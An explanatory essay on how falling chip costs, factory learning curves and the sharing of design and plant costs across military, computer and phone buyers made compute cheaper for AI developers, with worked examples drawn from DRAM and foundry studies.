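# How falling compute costs and ordinary uses of chips have driven AI progress

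## What compute costs and what a learning curve says about it

Modern AI systems get their abilities from very large amounts of arithmetic done on computer chips. That arithmetic had been getting cheaper for decades before AI developers became important customers of the chip industry. Most chips went into personal computers, phones, games consoles and the servers behind ordinary internet services. Economists use the word spillover for a benefit that one activity gives another without being paid for it, and AI researchers seem to have received a large one from other people's chip purchases. Its size depends on why chips became cheaper. If manufacturers learned to cut costs by making a great many chips, each phone and console sold brought later AI systems a little closer, but those sales mattered far less if laboratory research would have cut costs on much the same schedule anyway.

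### Compute and its price

Researchers count calculation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. An AI system's compute is the total FLOP it takes to train or run it. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states over AI, treats compute as a stock and speed as a flow. A machine that performs a quadrillion operations a second completes about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds).

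Developers use compute for training and inference. Training fits a model to data by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The largest models have trillions of parameters. Inference is running the finished model for users. Extra inference compute can also improve results, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, for instance when a system generates many candidate answers and picks the best. Training takes more compute than inference for each piece of text processed. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) counts a training step as three times the work of a forward pass, the single run through the model that produces an output.

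Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. For example, a $20,000 chip with a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP/s has a price-performance of 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Training rarely reaches the rated speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes that developers achieve 40 percent of it. At that rate, a thousand of these chips, costing $20 million, would complete about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. If the price of the chip halves, the same $20 million buys two thousand chips, which would complete about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time. Developers also pay for electricity and cooling, so halving the price of the chip does not quite halve the cost of a FLOP.

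The developer can put the extra compute into a larger model with more data, or into more experiments at the old size. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) uses a simple formula for the first choice, in which a model's error falls as 1/x^k, where x is the number of FLOP and k is a positive constant. Returns diminish steeply when k is small. With k at 0.05, an illustrative value, doubling the compute cuts the error by only about 3 percent. Even so, a company buys much more compute when the price falls. If it minimises the sum of its error and its compute bill, with each FLOP costing p, the best x is (k/p)^(1/(k+1)). Halving p then raises x by a factor of 1.9, and the company spends almost as much as before.

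Cheaper hardware also lets poorer developers train models that only rich ones could previously afford. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the "access effect" and distinguishes it from the "performance effect", which is that a given budget now buys a better model. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, have the same two effects and can happen without any change in chips.

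### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published a study of how the cost of an airplane fell as a factory built more of them. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of Boeing's wartime bomber plant, describes what Wright did: he plotted cost against each airplane's place in the production sequence, and the curve became a straight line when both axes were logarithmic. A straight line of that kind corresponds to the formula

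cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit and b sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies cost by 2^(−b), and so removes the same fraction every time. That fraction, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate. (Machine-learning engineers use the same name for an unrelated setting.) Most published learning rates lie between 5 and 40 percent, according to a survey that Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018) cite in *Wright meets Markowitz*. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly show a rate near zero.

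Take a learning rate of 20 percent. Then 2^(−b) = 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. Halving the cost takes 1/b doublings, or about 3.1, and 3.1 doublings multiply cumulative output by 8.6. A manufacturer that has made a million chips must reach 8.6 million to halve the cost, and about 74 million to halve it again. Small changes in the rate make a great difference to these figures:

| Learning rate | b | Doublings to halve cost | Growth in cumulative output |
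|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | 13.5 | 11,700-fold |
| 10% | 0.152 | 6.6 | 96-fold |
| 20% | 0.322 | 3.1 | 8.6-fold |
| 30% | 0.515 | 1.9 | 3.8-fold |
| 40% | 0.737 | 1.4 | 2.6-fold |

Under the formula, the effect of a new group of customers on cost depends on how much they buy relative to everything the industry has made before. At a 20 percent learning rate, buyers who add a tenth to cumulative output lower the cost by 3 percent, while buyers who double it lower the cost by 20 percent. Even a large group of new customers may therefore lower the cost only slightly if the industry has already produced a great deal.

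The usual explanation for the pattern is learning by doing, in which costs fall as producers gain experience. Wright's own list of causes was wider, including more proficient workers but also the spreading of machine set-up time over more units. Mishina points out that the list closely matches Adam Smith's account of the division of labour in a pin factory. Some of those savings are economies of scale, which depend on a factory's current monthly output, whereas learning depends on its total output to date. In a growing industry both measures of output rise together, so statistical analysis can seldom separate their effects.

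*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright was also studying a fixed design. A learning curve may stop holding when the product changes. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) give the example of the Model T Ford, which followed Wright's law quite well from 1909 until Ford replaced it with better and more expensive cars. Chips change every few years, so anyone who draws a learning curve for them has to choose a unit, such as the transistor (the tiny switch from which engineers build chips), even though a transistor today differs a good deal from one made in 1970.

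### Moore's law, and why the two are hard to tell apart

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, explained that putting more components on one piece of silicon lowers the cost of each, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. Past a certain point, though, yield (the share of chips that work) drops and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest in circuits with about 50 components. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore extended the trend to 65,000 by 1975 using a line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling about every two years, the version now known as Moore's law.

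Nothing in that trend refers to how many chips anyone has made. Its horizontal axis is the calendar. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, generalise it to any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage a year:

cost = A × e^(−mt)

where t is time in years and m is the rate of decline. Now suppose that cumulative output grows exponentially, as z × e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's formula gives

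cost = a × z^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

which is Moore's formula with m = bg. If the learning rate is 20 percent and cumulative output doubles every two years, cost falls 20 percent every two years, and a price chart cannot show whether experience or the calendar was responsible. The economist Devendra Sahal made this point in 1979. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, call the two laws "observationally equivalent" under steady growth. Their transistor data, which span 38 years, show how close the match can be. Dividing the yearly rate of price decline by the growth rate of cumulative output gives a b of 0.86, and fitting Wright's law directly gives 0.85.

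Uneven sales help less than one might expect, because cumulative output is a running total and a boom or slump in one year barely changes it. Lafond and colleagues' approximation implies that if output grows about 10 percent a year, the variance of growth in cumulative output is only a twentieth of the variance of growth in yearly output.

A learning curve can also appear when falling costs cause production to grow, rather than the reverse. *How useful are learning curves, really?*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, gives the example of a hypothetical solar industry whose costs fall 20 percent every two years for reasons unrelated to production. Each price cut doubles demand, so cumulative output also doubles every two years. Plotting cost against cumulative output then shows a perfect 20 percent learning curve, even though experience did nothing to lower costs.

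The choice between Wright's law and a pure time trend hardly affects forecasts of next year's price in a steadily growing industry, but it greatly affects estimates of what chips would have cost without the other customers. Suppose that cumulative chip output grew a hundredfold over some period, and that without games and phones it would have grown only tenfold. Under Wright's law with a 20 percent learning rate, the smaller output would have left chips 2.1 times as expensive at the end of the period as they actually were, while under a pure time trend the price would have been the same.

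To tell whether making more of something lowers its cost, researchers need an episode in which production jumped or collapsed for reasons unrelated to price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used American military records from one such episode, the Second World War, in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020). Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour per car kept falling. Across hundreds of products, the economists attributed the decline in costs about equally to experience and to a time trend. The Boeing bomber plant that Mishina studied fits a learning curve less well. Labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944, then rose to 21,357 by that December as the plant cut production, even though its accumulated experience was still growing.

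The wartime study is the better guide because it covers far more products, and it is strong evidence that production experience has some effect. But its even split is an average over very different products, none of which was a modern chip. Its measure of experience also captures anything else that grew along with production, including research that large orders paid for.

### Four routes from one use of chips to another

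Learning by doing is one of four ways that buying chips for games, for example, can help someone who wants chips for AI. Chip factories process wafers, which are discs of silicon that each carry many chips. As a factory processes more wafers, its engineers find and remove the causes of defects, which raises the yield, the share of chips that work. If an AI chip is later made with the same manufacturing process, it starts from that higher yield. It is uncertain how much of this experience lasts. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found from the records of a commercial aircraft maker that experience faded with time and that only part of it carried over to the next generation of product.

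Chips also get cheaper when more buyers share the fixed costs. The engineering behind a chip costs the same whether the maker sells a thousand copies or fifty million, and Moore proposed in his 1965 article to "amortize the engineering over several identical items". If a design costs $500 million, each buyer must contribute $500 if there are a million of them, but only $10 if there are fifty million. The cost of a factory is likewise spread over all the products made there. If the other buyers leave, those who remain lose this saving and must cover the whole cost of the next design, whereas the savings from a factory's production experience at least partly last.

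Manufacturing experience and shared fixed costs can lower the cost for every buyer who relies on the same factories or the same chip, whatever the buyer uses it for. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* describes integrated circuits as general-purpose technologies, since better standard processors and memory improve all the larger systems that contain them. But a processor designed for one task may suit another badly. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies developed to draw images, perform many simple calculations at once. Neural networks, the kind of model behind modern AI, need vast numbers of multiplications and additions that a chip can do side by side, so GPUs suited them. A chip that could only decode video would have been useless for training, however cheap it was to make.

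The fourth route is the spread of software and techniques, and the same restriction applies. Once programmers have written tools that divide a calculation among thousands of small processing units, another group can copy them at almost no cost, provided that its calculations divide up in a similar way. A learning curve for chips would leave out most of this benefit, because reused software lets a developer get more useful work from a chip without changing what the chip costs to make.

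### Cost and price

Wright's law concerns the cost of making something, but an AI developer's budget depends on the market price, which can move quite differently. The price the government paid for Boeing's B-17 bomber fell by 40 percent between the first and last production models, from $242,200 to $144,824, while labour per airframe fell almost tenfold. Materials made up most of the cost of an airplane, and workers' growing experience did little to reduce the cost of materials. Rising input prices can even outweigh learning for a time. McNerney and colleagues mention that more expensive silicon raised the cost of solar cells in 2005 and 2006.

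A chip's price includes the seller's margin as well as the cost of making it. If a chip costs $4,000 to make and sells for $20,000, halving the cost and passing on all the savings lowers the price by only 10 percent, and a seller without close competitors need not lower it at all. Prices can also fall before costs do, as when a company sells at a low price at first because it expects its costs to fall with experience. Most research on learning curves nevertheless uses prices, because cost figures are often unavailable, and Lafond and colleagues warn that this biases the results whenever prices and costs change at different rates. In a shortage, the two may move in opposite directions. When factories are full, another million orders for phones or consoles can raise what an AI developer pays this year, even as the manufacturer learns from the extra production how to make the next million more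 cheaply.

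## What chip factories learn from volume, and who else benefits

When a factory starts making a new kind of chip, as many as nine in ten may be defective. With enough practice, that share may fall below one in ten. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) describe learning by doing in chip production as this rise in yield. How much AI developers have benefited from earlier chip purchases depends on how far this learning spreads to other companies and, above all, on whether it lasts when the factory moves on to a new generation of chip.

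### How a factory raises its yield

A wafer goes through hundreds of operations, in which machines coat it with thin layers of material, print patterns on the layers and etch parts of them away. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, studied factories that were making features as small as 0.35 micrometres (a human hair is about 100 micrometres wide). At that scale, a stray particle can ruin a chip. So can a "parametric" error, in which a step falls outside its physical tolerance, for instance by leaving a layer too thick.

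A failed test at the end of the line shows that a chip is faulty, but not which of the hundreds of operations caused the fault. Engineers have to work backwards from the failures to the likely steps, change them, and see whether the next wafers come out better. Science is only a partial guide, because many steps rest on know-how that nobody fully understands, and a new step can interact badly with old ones that used to work. A factory manager told Appleyard and colleagues that every new module, or group of related steps, "will have at least one major problem to solve."

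Each problem solved lowers the cost of a working chip, because a wafer costs the same to process however many of its chips work:

cost per working chip = cost of wafer / (chips per wafer × yield)

If a wafer costs $1,000 and carries 100 chips, a factory with a 10 percent yield gets ten working chips at $100 each. At a 90 percent yield, it gets ninety at $11.11 each. Under Wright's law with a learning rate of 20 percent, a ninefold fall in cost takes nearly ten doublings of cumulative output.

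Improving yield saves the most when yield is low. Raising it from 10 to 20 percent halves the cost of each working chip, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent lowers the cost only from $12.50 to $11.11, and a perfect yield would save just another $1.11. Decades of falling prices therefore needed new manufacturing processes that fit more transistors on each wafer, and each new process brings new defects. If engineers had to learn everything again for each process, what they learned from making chips for computer buyers in 1990 would do little for anyone buying chips today.

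Factories differ a good deal in their early yields. Appleyard and colleagues compared eight processes for making the same type of memory chip, assuming a wafer cost of $1,000. If every chip had worked, each would have cost $15 on average. Poor yields made one early producer's chips cost almost $14 more than those from the best process. The gaps narrowed over time but had not closed after three years.

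Hatch and Mowery (1998) found in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that the learning curve came from deliberate work to improve yields, not from production volume alone. In earlier research, which Appleyard and colleagues summarise, Hatch and Mowery had found that factories could learn faster by assigning more engineers to experiments on parametric defects. Those engineers were scarce, and when a factory introduced a new process, they left their work on existing ones to debug it.

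This weakens the simplest spillover argument, that each phone or console sold automatically makes the next chip cheaper. A sale helps if it pays for engineers or gives them more wafers to study, and a company with a large enough research budget could pay the engineers without the sale. But that budget could not entirely replace volume production, because memory makers' development plants ran at volumes too low to fully reproduce the conditions of a commercial factory. Hatch and Mowery found that some of the knowledge gained in development was lost when a process moved to the factory that would use it.

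### Seven generations of memory chips

Irwin and Klenow had quarterly figures for 1974 to 1992 on dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. The figures cover 32 firms and seven generations of chips, from the 4K (about 4,000 bits) to the 16M (about 16 million bits), with each generation storing four times as much as the one before.

The data include prices and shipments but not production costs, so the economists inferred costs from a model of competition. Each firm in the model chooses its output knowing that a larger output lowers the market price, which implies

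cost = price × (1 − s/1.8)

where s is the firm's market share and 1.8 is the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price rises by one percent. A firm with 18 percent of the market that sells a chip for $10 must then have a cost of $9. "Cost" here means the cost of making one more chip, minus the future savings that the firm expects from the experience. This allows for the fact that firms sometimes sell new chips at a loss in order to learn.

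In the model, a firm's experience is its own cumulative output plus a fraction of everyone else's. That fraction averaged 0.28 for firms in the same country and 0.32 for firms abroad, and there was no evidence that knowledge spread more easily within a country than across borders. A firm therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. But rivals together make many more chips, so a firm can gain more experience from their output than from its own. If a firm has made 10 million chips and its rivals 40 million, the rivals' output adds the equivalent of about 12 million chips to the firm's experience.

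The table gives Irwin and Klenow's learning rate for each generation, first without a time trend in the model and then with one. (The 16K chip had two versions.) The last column shows how much experience from the previous generation counts, unit for unit, towards the current one.

| Generation | Learning rate | Learning rate with time trend | Weight of previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 21.5% | 22.0% | – |
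| 16K | 28.7% | 20.1% | 0.36 |
| 16K, 5-volt | 14.0% | 18.5% | 0.00 |
| 64K | 22.9% | 22.1% | 0.31 (not significant) |
| 256K | 19.6% | 21.3% | 0.00 |
| 1M | 18.4% | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| 4M | 18.7% | 31.5% | 0.00 |
| 16M | 16.0% | 6.7% | 0.00 |

The average learning rate is 20 percent without the time trend and 18 percent with it, which is fairly good evidence that experience mattered and that costs were not just falling over time. The evidence is much stronger for the early generations than for the last three, where adding a trend gives estimates from 1 to 32 percent.

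The last column bears on a claim that was popular in the 1980s, when American chip makers were losing the memory market to Japanese firms. Its supporters called DRAM a "technology driver", a simple product made in such numbers that manufacturers learned from it how to make everything else. The Semiconductor Industry Association called it the "bellwether for the industry", and a federal working group wrote in 1987 that experience with such a chip could give other chips better starting yields and faster improvement. If that were right, every memory chip sold for a home computer would have helped make all later chips cheaper, including those that now train AI.

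Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM helped enough to matter with the next in only two cases, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. In the others, a firm seems to have gained almost nothing from having made the previous generation. Consistent with this, seven firms with no DRAM experience successfully entered the market at the 64K generation, while five experienced ones left. Product cycles lasted three to five years, so whatever a firm learned was soon out of date. If experience with one memory chip helps so little with the next, it seems unlikely to help much with processors, which are less similar.

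The result can rule out only so much, partly because the 64K estimate is nearly as large as the 16K one but too imprecise to rely on. The model also treats the research a firm did before starting a generation as a fixed advantage or disadvantage, separate from experience. If profits from one generation paid for research on the next, early buyers helped later ones in a way the last column leaves out.

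A later study of the same industry, Siebert's *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms* (2010), found an effect in one of the cases where Irwin and Klenow found none. Doubling a firm's output of 64K chips lowered its cost of making 256K chips by 12.7 percent, though the benefit disappeared after one generation. Both studies used data from the market research company Dataquest, but Irwin and Klenow's formula adds old output to new in a single total, while Siebert's gives each its own learning curve.

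Siebert's main concern was that firms sell several generations of chips at once, so a new chip takes sales from the firm's older ones. Allowing for this changes the estimated learning rate a great deal, but not always in the same direction. For the 256K chip, it raised the rate from 11.7 to 20.9 percent. In an earlier paper on the 64K chip, *Learning by doing and multiproduction effects over the life cycle* (2002), it lowered the rate from 51 to 28 percent. The earlier paper estimated how strongly firms competed, while the later one assumed a level of competition. When costs have to be inferred from prices, choices like these can matter as much as the data, so the often-repeated learning rate of "about 20 percent" is less exact than it seems.

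### Contract factories

The companies that design AI processors often have no factories. Nvidia, the leading designer, orders its chips from foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The largest foundry company is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024; substantially revised February 2026) uses the prices that foundries' customers paid between 2004 and 2019 to estimate how foundries learn. The data come from a quarterly survey that covers about a fifth of the wafers made for firms without factories. The survey omits the foundries' names, so the model treats each country as a single firm. That is reasonable for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but less so elsewhere.

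The model resembles Irwin and Klenow's. Each foundry chooses how much to produce, and its price is a markup over a cost that takes future learning into account. The cost of a wafer depends on local wages, the complexity of the chip and the foundry's experience, H. It is proportional to H^(−0.364), which means that doubling H lowers it by 22.3 percent. Experience is

H = 1 + (own output on this process) + 0.18 × (own output on other processes) + 0.14 × (other countries' output on this process)

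A wafer the foundry made itself with the same process therefore counts about seven times as much toward its learning as one made abroad. The 0.18 figure is the important difference from the memory study, because it means foundries learn something about each process from all their others.

The 22.3 percent estimate depends heavily on those last two terms. When Goldberg and colleagues assumed that foundries learn only from their own output on the same process, the estimate was 4.5 percent. Adding experience on other processes raised it to 12.4 percent, and adding foreign output raised it to 22.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16.4 to 27.9.

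Prices for the 90-nanometre process show why. Taiwan and Japan introduced it at high prices that fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which then fell slowly. If foundries can learn only from their own experience, the slow fall in China's price looks like a failure to learn and lowers the estimate of learning. If they can also learn from others, China's low starting price is a sign that its engineers began with knowledge already gained in Taiwan and Japan.

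But a latecomer may start at low prices for other reasons. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out temporary subsidies to new Chinese production, although they point out that other late entrants also started at low prices. Better equipment is harder to rule out, because the model allows for cost changes that affect all processes in a given quarter but not for those that affect only one. If toolmakers improve the machines for the 90-nanometre process, a foundry that buys them later will start with lower costs even if nobody has learned anything from production. The economists accept that their foreign term may partly measure such general progress.

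The estimates also changed a lot between versions. A summary of the original version, NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), gives a learning rate of 3.4 percent within a process and about 4.7 percent with sharing among a firm's processes. The revised rate with sharing is more than twice as high. Learning across borders is substantial in both versions, so that result is steadier. The technology-driver claim depends on the revised estimate of sharing between processes, which needs more caution.

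### Why the two studies disagree about later chips

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two industries work. According to *The impact of market demand and innovation on market structure* (Siebert and Zulehner, 2009), a DRAM maker had to build new plants with different technology to introduce a new generation. TSMC runs many processes at once and keeps selling chips made with the older ones for years. In the 1990s, Appleyard and colleagues found that foundries tended to change their processes in small steps and made new products fit what the process could do. New processes that reused most of the old steps also took less time to develop, and engineers could still use what they knew about those steps.

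The studies also measure different things. Irwin and Klenow estimated a separate weight for each pair of successive generations, and found that experience carried over between some pairs but not others. Goldberg and colleagues estimated one weight for all processes, so their estimate of 0.18 doesn't distinguish between experience shared evenly and a few pairs sharing a great deal while the rest share nothing. It lies between the two memory weights that mattered, 0.13 and 0.36. Their formula also counts experience indefinitely, whereas Irwin and Klenow's stops counting it after one generation.

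Foundries also differ from memory makers in that they mostly sell wafers rather than chips. Under a typical foundry contract, the manufacturer guarantees a minimum yield, and the customer bears the cost of defects the guarantee doesn't cover. TSMC guaranteed one customer a 65 percent yield on the first 300 wafers. If the yield then rises to 90 percent, the customer gets more working chips from each wafer, but the wafer's price need not change. Wafer prices therefore reflect less of the improvement in yield than chip prices would, and the total cost per working chip may fall by more than 22 percent with each doubling.

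The foundry study is the more relevant of the two for AI processors because it covers the kind of factory that makes them, in a more recent period. It supports a modest version of the technology-driver claim, in which experience with other processes helps, but much less than experience with the same process.

### AI chips on shared production lines

Goldberg and colleagues' formula bases experience on output "sold to all buyers", so wafers made for phone companies count in full towards lowering the cost of an AI chip on the same process. Suppose a foundry has processed 900,000 wafers on its newest process for phone and computer companies and 100,000 for an AI chip designer. It has also processed 5 million on other processes, and foundries abroad have made 1 million with the newest one. The foundry's experience is then about 2.04 million wafers, with 1,000,000 from its own newest process,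 900,000 credited from its other processes and 140,000 credited from foundries abroad. Without the phone and computer orders on the newest process, experience would be 1.14 million and each wafer would cost 24 percent more. Without the output on other processes and abroad either, experience would be only 100,000 and a wafer would cost three times as much as in the original example.

Carry-over makes the latest phones less important, because the foundry could have drawn on its other experience without them. It also means that people who bought quite different chips years earlier deserve some of the credit. The threefold figure is an extreme case because it assumes that nobody would have replaced the missing orders with research. Hatch and Mowery's findings suggest that a determined company could have replaced at least some of them.

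AI designers have a further reason to prefer a process that other customers have already used, because their chips are large. As a factory gains experience, it reduces the number of defects per square centimetre, and a large chip is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the defect density and A is the chip's area. If engineers reduce D from 0.5 to 0.1 while making chips of 1 square centimetre, the yield of those chips rises from 61 to 90 percent. For an AI processor of 8 square centimetres, the same improvement raises the yield from 2 to 45 percent and cuts the cost of a working chip by a factor of about 25. The actual difference is smaller, because real defects tend to cluster and designers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip and still sell it. It still makes sense to fix the worst defects while making small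 chips, before making large ones.

Some of what a factory learns from making one chip doesn't carry over to another, even on the same production line. Each design needs its own photomasks, the stencils through which light prints the circuit, and Irwin and Klenow cite an argument that much of the improvement in yield comes from correcting them. The designer of a new AI chip has to pay for those corrections whatever the factory has made before. AI systems also need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips placed beside the processor. If the pattern of 1974 to 1992 still holds for DRAM, what factories learned from making memory for old computers and consoles has done little to make today's memory cheaper.

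## How military, computer and phone buyers paid for better chips

Much of what a factory learns goes out of date, but its customers also pay for things that other buyers can share, such as chip designs, machines and the factory itself. The $500 million design in the earlier example adds $500 to the cost of each chip if there are a million of them, and $5 if there are a hundred million. If each chip also costs $50 to make, the total falls from $550 to $55. Newcomers with small orders save far more from this sharing than existing customers with large ones, and AI researchers were such newcomers for most of the history of computing. A buyer who wants a million chips saves $495 on each by joining customers who already buy 99 million, while those customers save about 5 cents a chip.

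A company that wants its own AI chip has to cover the whole design cost itself. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) put the cost of producing a specialised chip with the latest technology at about $80 million in 2018. They also cite TSMC's plan for a $19.5 billion plant to make chips with its 3-nanometre process (newer processes have smaller numbers). Spread over 20,000 chips, the $80 million comes to $4,000 each, which a buyer of AI processors might well accept. If the plant made only those 20,000 chips, it would add almost $1 million to the cost of each.

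The size of the market also affects whether anyone builds the plant. If a new process costs $10 billion to develop and equip and saves $20 per chip, it pays for itself only after 500 million chips. If AI developers want five million, they will get the new process only if phone or computer makers want most of the other 495 million.

### The rising price of a factory

Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a history of the American government's role in the industry, puts the price of a first-rate memory chip plant at about $200 million. TSMC's $19.5 billion plant, planned for 2022, cost nearly a hundred times as much, which works out to a doubling about every five years. Thompson and Spanuth find a slower rise of 11 percent a year over 25 years, or a doubling every six or seven years.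 Rock's law therefore seems somewhat too steep, although plants differ in size and in what they make. TSMC's company-wide capital budget for 2026 is $52 billion to $56 billion, according to VectorShift's summary of its results.

Chips became cheaper even as factories became more expensive, because each generation of factory produced much more capacity. Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, wrote that the price of a factory appeared to double with each three-year generation, while the capacity of a memory chip quadrupled. If the new factory makes as many chips as the old one, its cost per bit of memory falls by half. But to keep the factory full, the company has to sell four times as many bits, then quadruple its sales again three years later. AI researchers could have bought only a small fraction of that output.

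Even ordinary demand did not grow fast enough to cover the rising cost of making better chips. According to Thompson and Spanuth, the chip market grew by about 5 percent a year between 1996 and 2016, while the combined cost of factories and process development rose by 13 percent a year. The number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by 2014–16, and the remaining companies could spread their costs over the customers of those that had left.

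### Missiles and the Moon

The first integrated circuits, which put several components on one piece of silicon, were too expensive for almost anyone but governments. According to Laws (2019), *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*, the US Navy paid for 64 from Texas Instruments, at $1,000 each, for engineers to evaluate. In 1962 the engineers designing the guidance computer for the Apollo Moon missions bought 100 from Fairchild at $43.50 each. They then needed nearly 200,000 for the computer's first version, at $20 to $30 each. By November 1965 a Fairchild chip with two logic gates, twice as many as the Apollo chip, cost 99 cents, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). Apollo's strict testing may explain part of the price difference.

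The table uses Slomovic's figures to divide American shipments of integrated circuits between the government and everyone else. The division is an estimate for the years up to 1964.

| Year | Shipments to government ($ million) | Shipments to other buyers ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
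| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Laws writes that Apollo used 60 percent of American chip production in 1963, but by value that looks too high. The whole chip order for the first version of Apollo's computer was worth $4 million to $6 million, while the industry shipped $16 million of chips that year. By 1965 the Air Force's Minuteman II missile program had overtaken Apollo as the largest single customer for chips, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*.

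These orders also gave companies a reason to enter the business, because the first units sold at high prices. The government reduced the risk by paying while work was still in progress. It also wanted at least two suppliers for each chip, so companies shared their know-how with competitors. When Fairchild struggled to meet Apollo's demand, its engineers tried growing layers of silicon on the wafer, a method recently developed for single transistors. Laws reports that yields rose more than 25-fold. The method later allowed smaller and faster circuits.

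Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a report from about 1965, attributes the rapid advance of integrated circuits "in large part" to Air Force management. That claim is hard to reconcile with how the technology was invented. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit in 1958 without government money, though he knew the military was interested. The Air Force was then backing a different idea, which it called molecular electronics, and the Army and Navy had their own. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study that found defence projects had directly produced almost none of the major innovations in semiconductors.

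But no other customer could have taken the government's place early on. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors in 1960, decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series of computers. Within a few years private buyers were buying more than the government, so they might have started the market without it somewhat later. But government orders had already helped bring prices down by the time they came in.

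### Computers take over

In the mid-1960s the computer maker Burroughs planned to buy 20 million chips for one series of machines, while both versions of the Apollo computer together used about a million. The leading chip makers were short of capacity and less interested in Apollo's exacting orders, so Philco, which Ford had bought in 1961, made most of the chips for the second version. According to Slomovic, military and space customers' share of American semiconductor sales fell from 50 percent in 1960 to 10 percent in 1979, while the share for consumer products such as calculators and watches rose from 5 to 28 percent. Computers accounted for around 30 percent, or perhaps 40 counting the chips that IBM and others made for themselves.

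By then the military was too small a customer to have much influence over which chips manufacturers designed. It needed chips that tolerated heat and radiation and that stayed on sale for the lifetime of a weapon, but manufacturers preferred to design for the larger commercial market. By the late 1970s military systems were falling behind the best commercial ones. In 1979 the Defense Department began paying for its own fast chips, in a programme that started at about $200 million and had reached nearly $1 billion by 1988. Intel refused to take part, and by 1988 it was preparing a commercial processor with more than a million transistors. A small buyer benefits from other customers' spending only if it can use roughly the same chips. AI researchers of the time were better placed than missile designers because they could run their programs on ordinary computers.

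Personal computers multiplied the number of buyers. Gordon Bell, the computer engineer who wrote *The Revolution Yet to Happen* with Jim Gray, predicted in 1975 that a $1 million shared computer would sell for $8,000 in 1997. He was right, but he did not foresee that mass production would push prices even lower and bring sales of 100 million personal computers a year. At that volume, $10 from each sale would raise $1 billion a year. Intel, whose processors ran most of these machines, spent $183 billion on research and new factories over about a decade, according to Thompson and Spanuth.

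### Phones go first

When TSMC began to report its revenue by type of product in 2019, phones were the largest category. They brought in 49 percent of revenue that year, up from 45 percent in 2018, according to TSMC's *2019 Annual Report*. "High-performance computing" brought in 30 percent, down from 33. TSMC includes personal computers, tablets, servers, mobile base stations and games consoles in that category, so most of that 30 percent was not from AI. By 2024, high-performance computing had risen to 51 percent and phones had fallen to 35, Manufacturing Dive reported.

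Phone makers were also early users of new processes. TSMC's *2018 Business Overview* credits the rapid expansion of 7-nanometre production that year with winning "all leading smartphone launches", along with many other mobile and computing products. Revenue from the process tripled from 82 billion New Taiwan dollars in 2018 to 250 billion in 2019. Nvidia announced its first large AI processor on that process, the A100, in May 2020, well over a year after the phones went on sale. Phones again came first in the next generation. Apple sold phones with 5-nanometre chips from late 2020, and Nvidia announced its H100, made with a version of the same process, in March 2022. Phone makers have more reason to hurry because they release new models every year and sell them by the million, while designers of very large chips gain from waiting for yields to improve.

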